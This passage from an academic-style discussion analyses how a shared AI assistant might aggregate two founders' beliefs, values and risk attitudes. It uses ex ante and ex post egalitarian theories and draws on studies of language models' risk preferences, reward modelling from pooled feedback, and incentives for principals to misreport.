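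Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that theories like Buchak's explain Diamond's judgement badly, and they prefer a theory in which people value chances for their own sake. On a theory like Buchak's, whether the toss is better depends on the founders' own attitudes to risk. If both like risk, with r(p) = √p, their half chances of the holiday are worth about 14.1 units together, more than the 10 that Ana would get from the holiday. If both are cautious, with r(p) = p², the half chances are worth only 5 together, and the theory implies that the assistant should give Ana the holiday. But it would be strange if tossing a coin were fair only between people who like risk.

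### Equalising people's prospects

Under ex ante egalitarianism, an allocation is better when people's expected well-being is higher and more equal. Epstein and Segal derive a rule of this kind. They assume that if two allocations are equally good for society but people disagree about which they prefer, a coin flip between them is better than either one. They also assume that a 70–30 lottery between the two is as good as a 30–70 one. Together with the ex ante Pareto principle, expected utility for individuals and a continuity condition, these assumptions imply that the group's score is a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities.

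One simple version multiplies one founder's expected well-being by the other's. Giving the holiday to Ana scores 10 × 0 = 0, a fair toss scores 5 × 5 = 25, and a toss weighted 70–30 scores 7 × 3 = 21.

Now suppose the coin lands in Ana's favour. If the assistant starts its calculation again, giving her the holiday scores 0 and another toss scores 25, so it would keep tossing and neither founder would ever go. Epstein and Segal's solution is to count the chance that Ben has already had. If Ana goes now, each founder will have had an even chance over the whole procedure, which still scores 25. If the assistant tosses again, Ben will have had a three-quarters chance and Ana a quarter, which scores 7.5 × 2.5 = 18.75, so the assistant lets Ana go.

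Remembering the toss can leave the loser worse off. We can adapt an example from Epstein and Segal by adding two small bonuses. One bonus is worth 2 units to a founder, and both together are worth 3. The best plan beforehand is to toss a coin for the holiday and give each founder one bonus, so that each expects 7 units. If Ana wins, this plan gives her 12 units and Ben 2. An assistant that ignored the toss would then give Ben both bonuses, because the product of the founders' units would be 10 × 3 instead of 12 × 2. An assistant that remembers the toss sticks to the plan, so Ben gets only one bonus.

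Even with memory, an ex ante egalitarian could call a change harmless while knowing that the result will be a catastrophe. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines that climate change will either benefit people at high latitudes and harm those near the equator, or do the reverse. In both scenarios, the final distribution is much worse than it would be without climate change. But if everyone might be among the winners, nobody's expected well-being has to fall.

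### Equalising outcomes

Ex post egalitarianism is concerned with how well-being is distributed in each possible outcome. A common version adds up the square roots of people's well-being in each outcome, then averages these sums across outcomes. A transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the sum as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them.

Fleurbaey objects that this version makes the group too cautious even when inequality isn't at stake. Suppose the founders can either take a sure 4 units each or toss a coin that gives them 10 each or nothing. Both are risk-neutral, so each values the toss at 5 and prefers it. But the sum of their square roots is 4 for the sure amounts and averages only about 3.2 for the toss, so the assistant refuses a gamble that both founders want and that can't make them unequal.

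He solves the problem by replacing each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. With square-root aversion to inequality, this level for an outcome that gives the founders a and b is

e(a, b) = (½√a + ½√b)²

The assistant then chooses the option with the highest expected value of e. The gamble that leaves both founders with 10 or both with 0 now scores 5 and beats the sure 4. Waiting scores 2.5 in either state, the value of e for (10, 0), and splitting scores 6, the value for (6, 6). The assistant therefore splits whatever the probability of adoption.

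Fleurbaey proves that dominance and two weak Pareto conditions lead to a rule of this form. One Pareto condition covers sure outcomes, and the other covers risks that leave everyone equally well off in every state. Dominance lets us replace each outcome with its equal equivalent. Everyone then faces the same gamble and agrees about it, so the group's preference follows theirs. The proof assumes that expected well-being correctly measures each person's interests and that the evaluator has one set of probabilities. It therefore doesn't cover a founder who applies r(p) = p² to well-being.

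This rule gives the coin toss for the holiday the same score as simply giving the holiday to Ana, unless the assistant counts fair treatment as part of the outcome, as Broome proposed. *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) revisits how to do this.

### Mixing the two concerns

Some economists combine both kinds of egalitarianism. *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) traces the idea to a 1997 proposal by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, which Gajdos and Maurin extended in 2004. The table averages two scores from the square-root formula, one for the founders' expected well-being and one for their final outcomes. Every option has an expected total of 10 units.

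| Option | Ex ante score | Ex post score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A toss decides who gets 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| A toss decides whether both get 10 or neither does | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average distinguishes all three options, as many people would want. But Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the faults of both approaches. The mixed rule ranks the toss in the second row above a sure 3 each, although 3 each gives a better outcome however the coin lands. It also ranks a sure 4 each above the toss, although both founders would prefer the toss.

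Hayashi and Lombardi add that the last option isn't always the best. If the units stood for survival, this option would risk everyone's death, and some people would rather be certain that one person survives. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from concern for later generations, who would never exist if everyone died, but his model already includes everyone affected.

### When one founder gambles alone

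Fleurbaey's own rule has a different drawback, because it can make the assistant refuse a gamble that would raise one person's expected outcome without affecting anyone else. Suppose Ben has 6 units whatever happens, and Ana can choose between a sure 6 and an even chance of 13 or nothing. The gamble gives her 6.5 on average. But e(13, 6) is about 9.2 and e(0, 6) is 1.5, so the gamble scores about 5.3, less than the sure option's 6, and the assistant refuses it. If Ana were alone, or if Ben faced the same gamble on the same coin toss, the gamble would score 6.5 and the assistant would accept it.

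The assistant could give three-quarters of the weight to whoever is worse off in each state and a quarter to whoever is better off. Waiting would again score 2.5. The assistant would respect everyone's expected well-being whenever the same person is ahead in every state. But Ana's gamble changes who is ahead, so it would still rank below the sure 6.

The problem is awkward for decisions about the future, because the dead are the only people who certainly face no risk. How well past generations lived could determine whether living people may take a risk. If we leave the dead out, the verdict depends on when we make it. Fleurbaey shows that this is hard to fix. If the group must respect dominance and also let any subgroup take a shared risk that its members want and that affects nobody else, it has to return to a weighted sum of expected utilities, which leaves no room for aversion to inequality.

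### Deciding as if fully informed

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) defends the ex post approach with a case about two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will both go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them medicine. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both boys. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight (utility 0.8). The second would leave one boy with excellent sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get the better result. The ex ante Pareto principle favours the risky second medicine because it gives each boy a higher expected utility (0.825).

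Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew who would be lucky, she would rightly choose 0.8 for both, because helping the worse-off boy matters more than a slightly larger total. Since she would choose the same medicine whichever boy was lucky, she already knows what she would do with full information, and they argue that it would be irrational to choose differently.

It may not be enough for Teresa to tell the unlucky boy that she did the best she could for him, given what she knew. If she could have found out who would be lucky without giving anything up, she should have done so, and the boy could complain if she preferred to remain ignorant. Finding out is actually impossible, but it would not change her choice, so she can act as if she had found out.

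The principle allows some gambles. If only Adam were ill, a fully informed Teresa would choose the risky medicine in one state and the safe one in the other. She can't tell in advance which one she would choose with full information, so she may go by his expected utility.

However, full information alone doesn't favour equality. If Teresa cared only about the total, she would choose the risky medicine in both states. She would also choose it if she had square-root aversion to inequality, since e(1, 0.65) is about 0.816. The argument works only if she gives the worse-off boy more priority than square-root aversion does. The founders' case is easier, because splitting gives a larger total and more equal shares.

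Another objection is that equal chances may make an unequal outcome less unfair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't take a side but show that their principle can allow for this. Teresa would then compare 0.8 for each boy with an outcome in which one boy has 0.65 but had an even chance of excellent sight. If that chance matters enough, a fully informed Teresa would choose the risky medicine.

A critic could also object that if the world is truly random, Teresa isn't ignorant of anything, because there is no fact yet about who will be lucky. Fleurbaey replies that most practical risks come from ignorance of existing facts, and that even in a random world, someone who knows the final outcome knows more than someone who doesn't.

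The most important objection for a shared assistant concerns its role, since adults may want the risky medicine and claim a right to decide. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. That answer doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, who own their company. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that an agent may have good reason to do what two people both prefer if both have told it to pursue their expected interests.

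In 2009, a US task force advised against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. Screening would still have helped the women who turned out to have undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that doctors acting for individual patients should not recommend something that is bad for them on average. But they argue that public officials must also care about those who end up worst off, and might move resources from elsewhere to make screening worthwhile. A company's assistant is usually closer to the doctor than to the official.

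### Adding people's attitudes to risk

Fleurbaey's original rule uses expected well-being for everyone. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) extends the approach to people with different attitudes to risk. The method can start from any reasonable ranking of sure outcomes, and well-being need not be the same as utility for choices under risk.

Suppose a project has an even chance of giving Ana 16 units and Ben 4, or Ana 4 and Ben nothing. With square-root aversion to inequality, the assistant replaces the first outcome with 9 units each and the second with 1 each. It then finds the sure amount that each founder would consider as good as an even chance of 9 or 1. This is 5 for Ana, who is risk-neutral, and 4 for Ben, whose utility under risk is the square root of his well-being. The assistant applies its original ranking to these amounts, so the project is worth e(5,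 4), or about 4.5 units each. If both founders were risk-neutral, it would be worth 5 each.

Ben's caution therefore makes the assistant more careful with risky projects but, unlike in Harsanyi's sum, doesn't affect how it divides a sure $100. The method always satisfies dominance, so in Blessenohl's dilemma it goes against the founders' shared wish.

But it may break other rules of expected utility. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that, under mild assumptions, the group must judge each outcome by the worst-off person alone if it maximises expected utility, satisfies a stronger Pareto condition, and doesn't let attitudes to risk affect its ranking of sure outcomes. Waiting would then score 0. Strong priority for the worst-off can also change policy recommendations. An earlier result by Gollier implied that unemployment benefits should rise when wages fall, but Fleurbaey and Zuber find that with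 such priority benefits should stay fixed, so that the unemployed are fully insured.

They also consider cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, and tentatively suggest that a group should combine its members' beliefs in a separate, earlier step. Otherwise, the group's concern for equality may affect how it handles unknown probabilities.

### Fair chances by whose belief?

Everyone agrees on the founders' chances with a coin but not with the industry standard, so the fairness of waiting depends on whose probabilities the assistant uses. The last column of the table applies the square-root formula to the founders' expected well-being. Splitting scores 6 in every row.

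| Belief used | Ana expects | Ben expects | Ex ante score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's, 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Ben's, 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| The equal average, 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Each founder's own | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An ex ante egalitarian would choose to wait only if they evaluated each founder's prospects using that founder's own belief. The prospects then look generous and equal, but only because the assistant calculates them with probabilities that can't both be right. At the average belief, waiting is a fair lottery, but neither founder believes those odds. Ana thinks Ben has only one chance in five, and he thinks the same about her, so neither could honestly tell the other that waiting gives them an equal chance.

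Suppose the assistant lets the industry's decision settle who gets the holiday, so that Ana goes if the industry adopts E and Ben goes if it does not. Both founders prefer this to a coin toss, because each expects 8 units from it and only 5 from the toss. The total is 10 either way, so nothing is wasted. But Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose from a random process are owed more than equal chances beforehand. On this view, it must also be true that "the result could easily have gone the other way". The assistant can truthfully say this to the loser of a coin toss, but not to Ben if the standards committee had almost decided on E before the founders agreed to the arrangement, even if the founders' forecasts averaged 0.5.

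### Should people pay for their own mistakes?

Using Ana's own belief to calculate her prospects holds her responsible for that belief. If she is overconfident, the assistant takes a risk with her well-being that better-informed people would refuse. Hayashi and Lombardi's model allows different degrees of responsibility. In its ex ante version, the assistant assigns each founder a set of beliefs and calculates that founder's expected well-being from the least favourable one. It then gives extra weight to whoever is worse off.

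If Ana and Ben are fully responsible, each set contains only the founder's own belief, and the assistant waits. If each set includes every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, each founder expects only 2 units from waiting, so the assistant splits. Suppose instead that Ana's set runs from 0.65 to 0.8 and Ben's from 0.2 to 0.35. Each then expects 6.5 units from waiting, so the assistant still waits. It would stop preferring to wait once Ana's set extended down to 0.6 and Ben's up to 0.4, a third of the way from each founder's belief to the other's.

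Hayashi and Lombardi prove that the ordinary ex ante Pareto principle requires full responsibility. They prefer a weaker principle like Alon and Gayer's, which applies only when each person's beliefs favour the option for every person. The sets of beliefs may then include the founders' beliefs and any mixture of them, but nothing else. The ordinary principle has a more serious drawback in the ex post version, because it rules out any special concern for the worse-off.

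In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how a person's deliberate gambles turn out, from brute luck, which comes from risks they didn't choose. Many egalitarians object to inequality from brute luck but accept it from option luck.

This idea works well for founders who like risk. Suppose both know that the probability of adoption is 0.5 and have the risk function r(p) = √p. Each values waiting at about 7.1, so prefers it to a sure 6. Whoever loses understood the odds, made no mistake and could have insisted on splitting, so the winner seems to owe them nothing. This answers the complaint that waiting leaves the founders unequal, but not the one that it lowers their total.

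Mistaken beliefs fit less well, because people don't choose what to believe in the way they choose whether to gamble. Ben may have ignored good evidence, or he may have reasoned carefully from a misleading report. The person who made the mistake also doesn't always bear the loss. If the true probability was 0.5, Ana was as overconfident as Ben, yet she gets 10 units when the industry adopts E and he gets nothing. Leaving Ben with nothing because of his error would also mean rewarding Ana for an equally large one.

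Promising to compensate the loser fully would remove the reason to wait. If the founders share the 10 units from waiting equally, each gets 5, one less than from splitting. The assistant therefore can't rely on full compensation and has to decide in advance whether the loser will bear the loss. Ben has little claim on Ana's winnings if he knew her forecast, could have insisted on splitting and still chose to wait. His loss looks much more like brute luck if the assistant knew that their forecasts conflicted and never told him.

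## Can an assistant learn what its principals believe and what risks they accept?

An assistant needs to know both Ben's and Ana's forecasts to warn Ben that they conflict. It also needs to know what the founders value and how much risk they accept. It has to infer all this from what they say and do, but a single choice usually has several possible explanations.

### One choice, three explanations

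Suppose the assistant can get Ben either a sure bonus worth 6 units of well-being or a speaking slot at a conference that will take place only if the industry adopts E. Ben takes the bonus. He may value speaking at 10 units but give adoption a probability of only 0.25. He may put the probability at 0.5 but value speaking at only 5 units. Or he may put the probability at 0.5 and value speaking at 10 units, but be cautious, with r(p) = p². In each case the slot is worth 2.5 units to him, so the assistant could not tell which explanation is right even if it knew exactly how much the slot was worth to him.

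The explanation matters once the odds change. A forecaster might convince Ben that the probability of adoption is 0.7. If Ben had preferred the bonus only because he doubted adoption, the slot is now worth 7 units to him and he will want it. If he cares little about speaking, the slot is worth 3.5, and if he is cautious, it is worth 4.9, so in either case he would still take the bonus. If adoption becomes certain, a cautious Ben will want the slot too.

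Three further questions separate the explanations.

| Question | Ben doubts adoption | Ben cares little about speaking | Ben is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sure bonus is as good as a certain slot? | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| What sure bonus is as good as a fair coin toss for 10 units? | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| What chance of winning on a spinner is as good as a bet on adoption for the same prize? | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

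A guaranteed slot involves no risk, so Ben's answer shows only how much he values speaking. The coin has known odds, so his answer about it shows how cautious he is. Both spinner bets have the same prize, so he should prefer the one he thinks he is more likely to win, however cautious he is.

An answer of 0.25 to the spinner question could mean that Ben is sceptical about adoption, or that he finds every probability from 0.25 to 0.75 plausible and judges each bet by its worst case. To tell which, the assistant can ask the same question about a bet against adoption. Ben will answer 0.75 if he is sceptical, and 0.25 again if he is unsure and judging by the worst case.

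These questions also work only if a prize is worth the same to Ben whether or not the industry adopts E. If it is worth more to him in one state, he will bet like someone who thinks that state is more likely, as in Duffie's argument. The assistant then has to ask him why he prefers the bet.

### Asking people and watching them

Clatterbuck and colleagues review how well standard measures of attitudes to risk work. One measure is the price list, such as Charles Holt and Susan Laury's 2002 version, in which people choose ten times between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first choice and rises by ten percentage points each time. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier gamble at the fifth choice, and someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally switches at the seventh. Between 56%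 and 81% of Holt and Laury's participants were risk-averse, depending on the conditions.

Designers can also show people random pairs of gambles or ask them to pick a favourite from a short menu. Random pairs are easier to understand but reveal less per question.

Measurements of a person's attitude to risk often depend on the method used. When Holt and Laury reviewed the field in 2014, they found little correlation between the attitudes people showed in different tasks. Even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed with the method. Their own experiments showed that people are more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices, and become more cautious as the real stakes rise. An assistant that uses hypothetical questions to estimate its user's attitude to risk may therefore take risks that the user would refuse in practice.

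Asking people directly about their attitude to risk works better than one might expect. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in general, and the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs. People's attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and money correlated at about 0.5. A single underlying trait could explain about 60% of the variation in these attitudes, so the same person could still be relaxed about catching flights but careful about a pension.

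An assistant can also watch what its user does, for example in a trading app. It then doesn't have to rely on the user's memory, and it sees real decisions of the kind it will have to make. But it may not know which alternatives the user considered, so it could mistake someone who never noticed a riskier investment for someone who rejected it.

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical gambles. They suggest asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, sorting them into five broad classes, and then adjusting for each area of life. In their illustration, people who answer 0 or 1 arrive six hours before an international flight, while those who answer 9 or 10 arrive one hour before. A rough measure is enough for some decisions. For example, if the assistant already knows the founders' beliefs and values, it only needs to know whether a founder's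 r(0.8) is above 0.6 to tell whether that founder wants to wait.

More recent evidence suggests that a language model can learn something about a person's preferences from very few choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people in the United States to make 13 choices between lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with the agents' predictions. All the choices could affect their pay. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones, and 71% from the written instructions. Two well-chosen past choices were enough to predict the new ones as accurately as the written instructions did.

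But the same model got 65% right with no information about the person, so even 13 choices added only nine percentage points. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones and had known odds. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an assistant could apply what it learned to medical decisions, or learn what people believe about uncertain events.

The written instructions did worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from each person's choices, the match rose to 73%. People whose choices followed patterns like Allais's puzzle were harder to predict by either method, but especially from their own instructions. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, only 56% of participants had chosen the better one, which is not clearly above chance.

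If an assistant asks for both choices and instructions, the two may conflict. When they matched different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. So changing the assistant's underlying model could change how two founders are treated, even if neither had changed their mind.

### The models' own attitudes to risk

A user's instructions rarely cover every case, so the assistant's own tendencies will determine some choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated average returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, but the strength of their aversion varied nearly fourfold. Suppose one portfolio has an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an average return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%.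 According to the formulas fitted to the models' choices, the least cautious model would prefer the second portfolio and the most cautious would prefer the first.

The models ranked investments consistently, but how strongly they preferred one to another changed with the order of the options and with the addition of a third, clearly worse option. When two options are nearly equal in value, such irrelevant details can change which one a model picks.

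People's attitudes to risk may vary more than those of leading models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how boldly they acted at each level of perceived danger. The models clustered in a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. Five of the six models kept nearly the same order of boldness across the tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

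This design is meant to distinguish a model that misjudges a danger from one that is willing to accept it. It does so only partly, because danger ratings are not probabilities, and a rating of 60 may represent different levels of danger for different models. In the medical task, the scoring also penalised underestimating a patient's needs more than overestimating them, so a model with no special aversion to risk may have chosen urgent care to avoid the larger penalty.

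Six models are also too few to show how widely models differ, but a larger sample of copies of a single model varied less than people did. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares 100 agents running Llama-3.3-70B with 764 people in a game about searching for food near predators. The standard deviation of fitted attitudes to risk was 0.19 for the agents and 0.33 for the people. If an assistant's default is close to the average, it will suit many users fairly well, but someone like Kate, who books the restaurant that takes reservations, will have to correct it often.

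Training can change that default a lot. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 models with five standard tests and found that they ranged from very cautious to risk-loving. They then trained several models further on 178 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one test, a model could invest any part of $10 in a bet with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. The bet is favourable on average, so a risk-neutral investor would invest all $10. A small model from Mistral invested $5.65 on average before the extra training and $1.05 after it.

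Across five models, a 10% rise in scores on ethical questions went with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. Telling a model to love risk did not always make it take more. When given that instruction, the fully trained Mistral model still invested nothing in this test, whereas a version trained only to be harmless invested $9. Mistral's score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, which the researchers think may reflect greater pessimism. If so, some of its apparent caution could be a change in what it expects to happen. The five retrained models include older ones such as GPT-3.5, so the effect may differ in size in current systems.

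Developers can also train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two targets, one almost risk-neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched the target in each case.

Without extra training, an assistant has to understand a description of the attitude it should adopt. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues tested this in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) with three invented customers: one who avoids risk, one who accepts it, and one in between. For each customer, the systems answered 1,000 questions, each with four insurance options. GPT-5 chose the intended option 89.5% of the time, while GPT-4 and an older type of AI that reasons from past cases each did so 89.2% of the time.

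The language models were almost perfect for Alex and Chad, so their overall scores imply only about 70% for Brie. Mainali and colleagues suggest that a moderate attitude is hard to describe without words that also fit the extremes. The low score for Brie is a serious weakness because many real users are probably more like Brie. The language models were also given each customer's attitude, and the correct answers came from another computer model, so the test measured whether they could follow a description, not whether they could learn what a real person wants.

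### What pooled feedback leaves out

Many developers train an assistant by asking people which of two responses is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. Both approaches usually treat everyone's answers as if they came from one person.

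Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that if people differ in what they value, anonymous comparisons can't reveal which response has the highest average value. In one of their examples, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 4/3 and medium ones average 1, yet standard training favours medium summaries.

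This happens because a comparison records which response a person prefers but little about how strongly. In the example, people choose the response they prefer more reliably when their preference is stronger. Two-thirds of users slightly prefer a medium summary to a long one, and the rest strongly prefer the long one. The medium summary wins about 50.3% of these comparisons. The result can also depend on which responses the developers compare. Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 opinion survey questions and found that changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions.

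Their theorem concerns differences in values, but pooling also hides differences in beliefs and caution. If the developers ask Ana and Ben to compare waiting with splitting, both will say waiting is better. The reward model will learn to score waiting higher, although the founders agree only because their forecasts conflict. If news then convinces both that adoption is almost certain, Ben will want to split. But a reward model that stores only a score for each option has no record of his forecast to update, so it will still score waiting higher.

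The remedy is to record who gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues show that even knowing which pairs of answers came from the same person allows a better approximation. If every type of user judges every comparison, developers can train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores. They can also train the assistant directly, but if there are more than three types, any direct method that reliably finds the best average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Such a method learns only from agreements, which is a problem for anyone worried about spurious unanimity.

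Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, argue that training for the best average result can hide serious failures for some users or some kinds of request. They replace the average with measures that can give more weight to bad results, and report better safety scores with no significant loss in how often people prefer the model's answers. This makes training more cautious, but it doesn't teach the assistant how cautious Ben is.

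A shared assistant usually knows which founder is speaking, so it can keep a separate record of each founder's beliefs, values and attitude to risk. It still has to decide how to combine them. Under Anthropic's scheme, for example, Ana and Ben would both be users, so the assistant could not use their roles to decide whose forecast or caution should count for more.

### When principals have a reason to mislead

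An assistant that averages the founders' forecasts gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it must choose between the joint project, which brings each founder 10 units if the industry adopts E, and a sure 5.5 units each. With honest forecasts, the assistant takes the sure amount. If Ana claims to be 95% sure of adoption, the average rises to 57.5% and the assistant chooses the project. Ana values the project at 8 units, so she expects to gain 2.5 units from the change, while Ben expects to lose 3.5.

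A scoring rule rewards people for honest forecasts. In the quadratic version, a founder who reports probability q receives 1 − (1 − q)² points if the industry adopts E and 1 − q² if it does not. If Ana believes 0.8, an honest report earns her 0.84 points on average, and any other report earns less. But reporting 0.9 lowers her average by only 0.01, to 0.83, and any report above 0.9 would win her the project. If a point is worth one unit of well-being, the assistant would have to multiply the rewards by about 250 before Ana did better by being honest than by lying.

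Caution distorts the reports too. If Ana has r(p) = p² and cares only about her score, she will report 0.64 when she believes 0.8, because a more moderate report makes her score less risky. If she believes 0.7, she will report 0.5. An assistant that treated these reports as her beliefs would again confuse caution with doubt. It can avoid this by making the score Ana's chance of winning a fixed prize. However cautious she is, she then does best by maximising that chance, which means reporting what she believes.

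Scoring also requires an outcome the assistant can check. The industry's decision will be public whatever the company does, but the assistant can't score a forecast of how well a product would sell if the company never builds the product.

Attitudes to risk are harder to check, because no later event can show how cautious Ben really was. When both founders put the probability of adoption at 0.7 and only Ben was cautious, their valuations of such a project averaged 5.95, more than the sure 5.5 each. If Ben exaggerates his caution from r(p) = p² to r(p) = p³, the average falls to about 5.2 and the assistant takes the sure amount. By their real valuations, Ben gains 0.6 units and Ana loses 1.5.

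The assistant can't assume that everyone exaggerates their fears, because some people could gain by understating them. When it used Harsanyi's sum with equal weights to divide $100, Ben's caution left him with $25. If he had claimed to be risk-neutral, every division would have scored the same, and an equal one would have given him $50.

Experimenters encourage honest answers by carrying out one of a person's choices, picked at random. An assistant could do the same, but Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that most assistants won't when they first learn about a user. Even if an assistant did, a founder might accept one bad gamble to influence many of its later decisions.

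The same difficulty arises in assistance games, where a machine tries to help a person while learning what they want from their behaviour. When there is only one person, they benefit if the machine learns correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends the model to several people with different preferences, who may gain by misrepresenting what they want. The paper proves an impossibility result for a machine that learns from people who demonstrate their preferences strategically.

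The assistant can limit the problem by learning from choices that cost the principals something. Suppose it ignores what Ana says about adoption and watches what she buys for herself. To look more than 90% sure, she would have to pay 9 units for contracts that pay 10 if the industry adopts E. She values each contract at only 8, so she expects to lose 1 unit on each purchase. If the assistant needs to see three purchases before it believes her, she would expect to lose 3 units by pretending, more than the 2.5 she would gain from the project. Ben could likewise show that he is cautious by insuring his own investments. But the method favours whichever founder can better afford to pretend.
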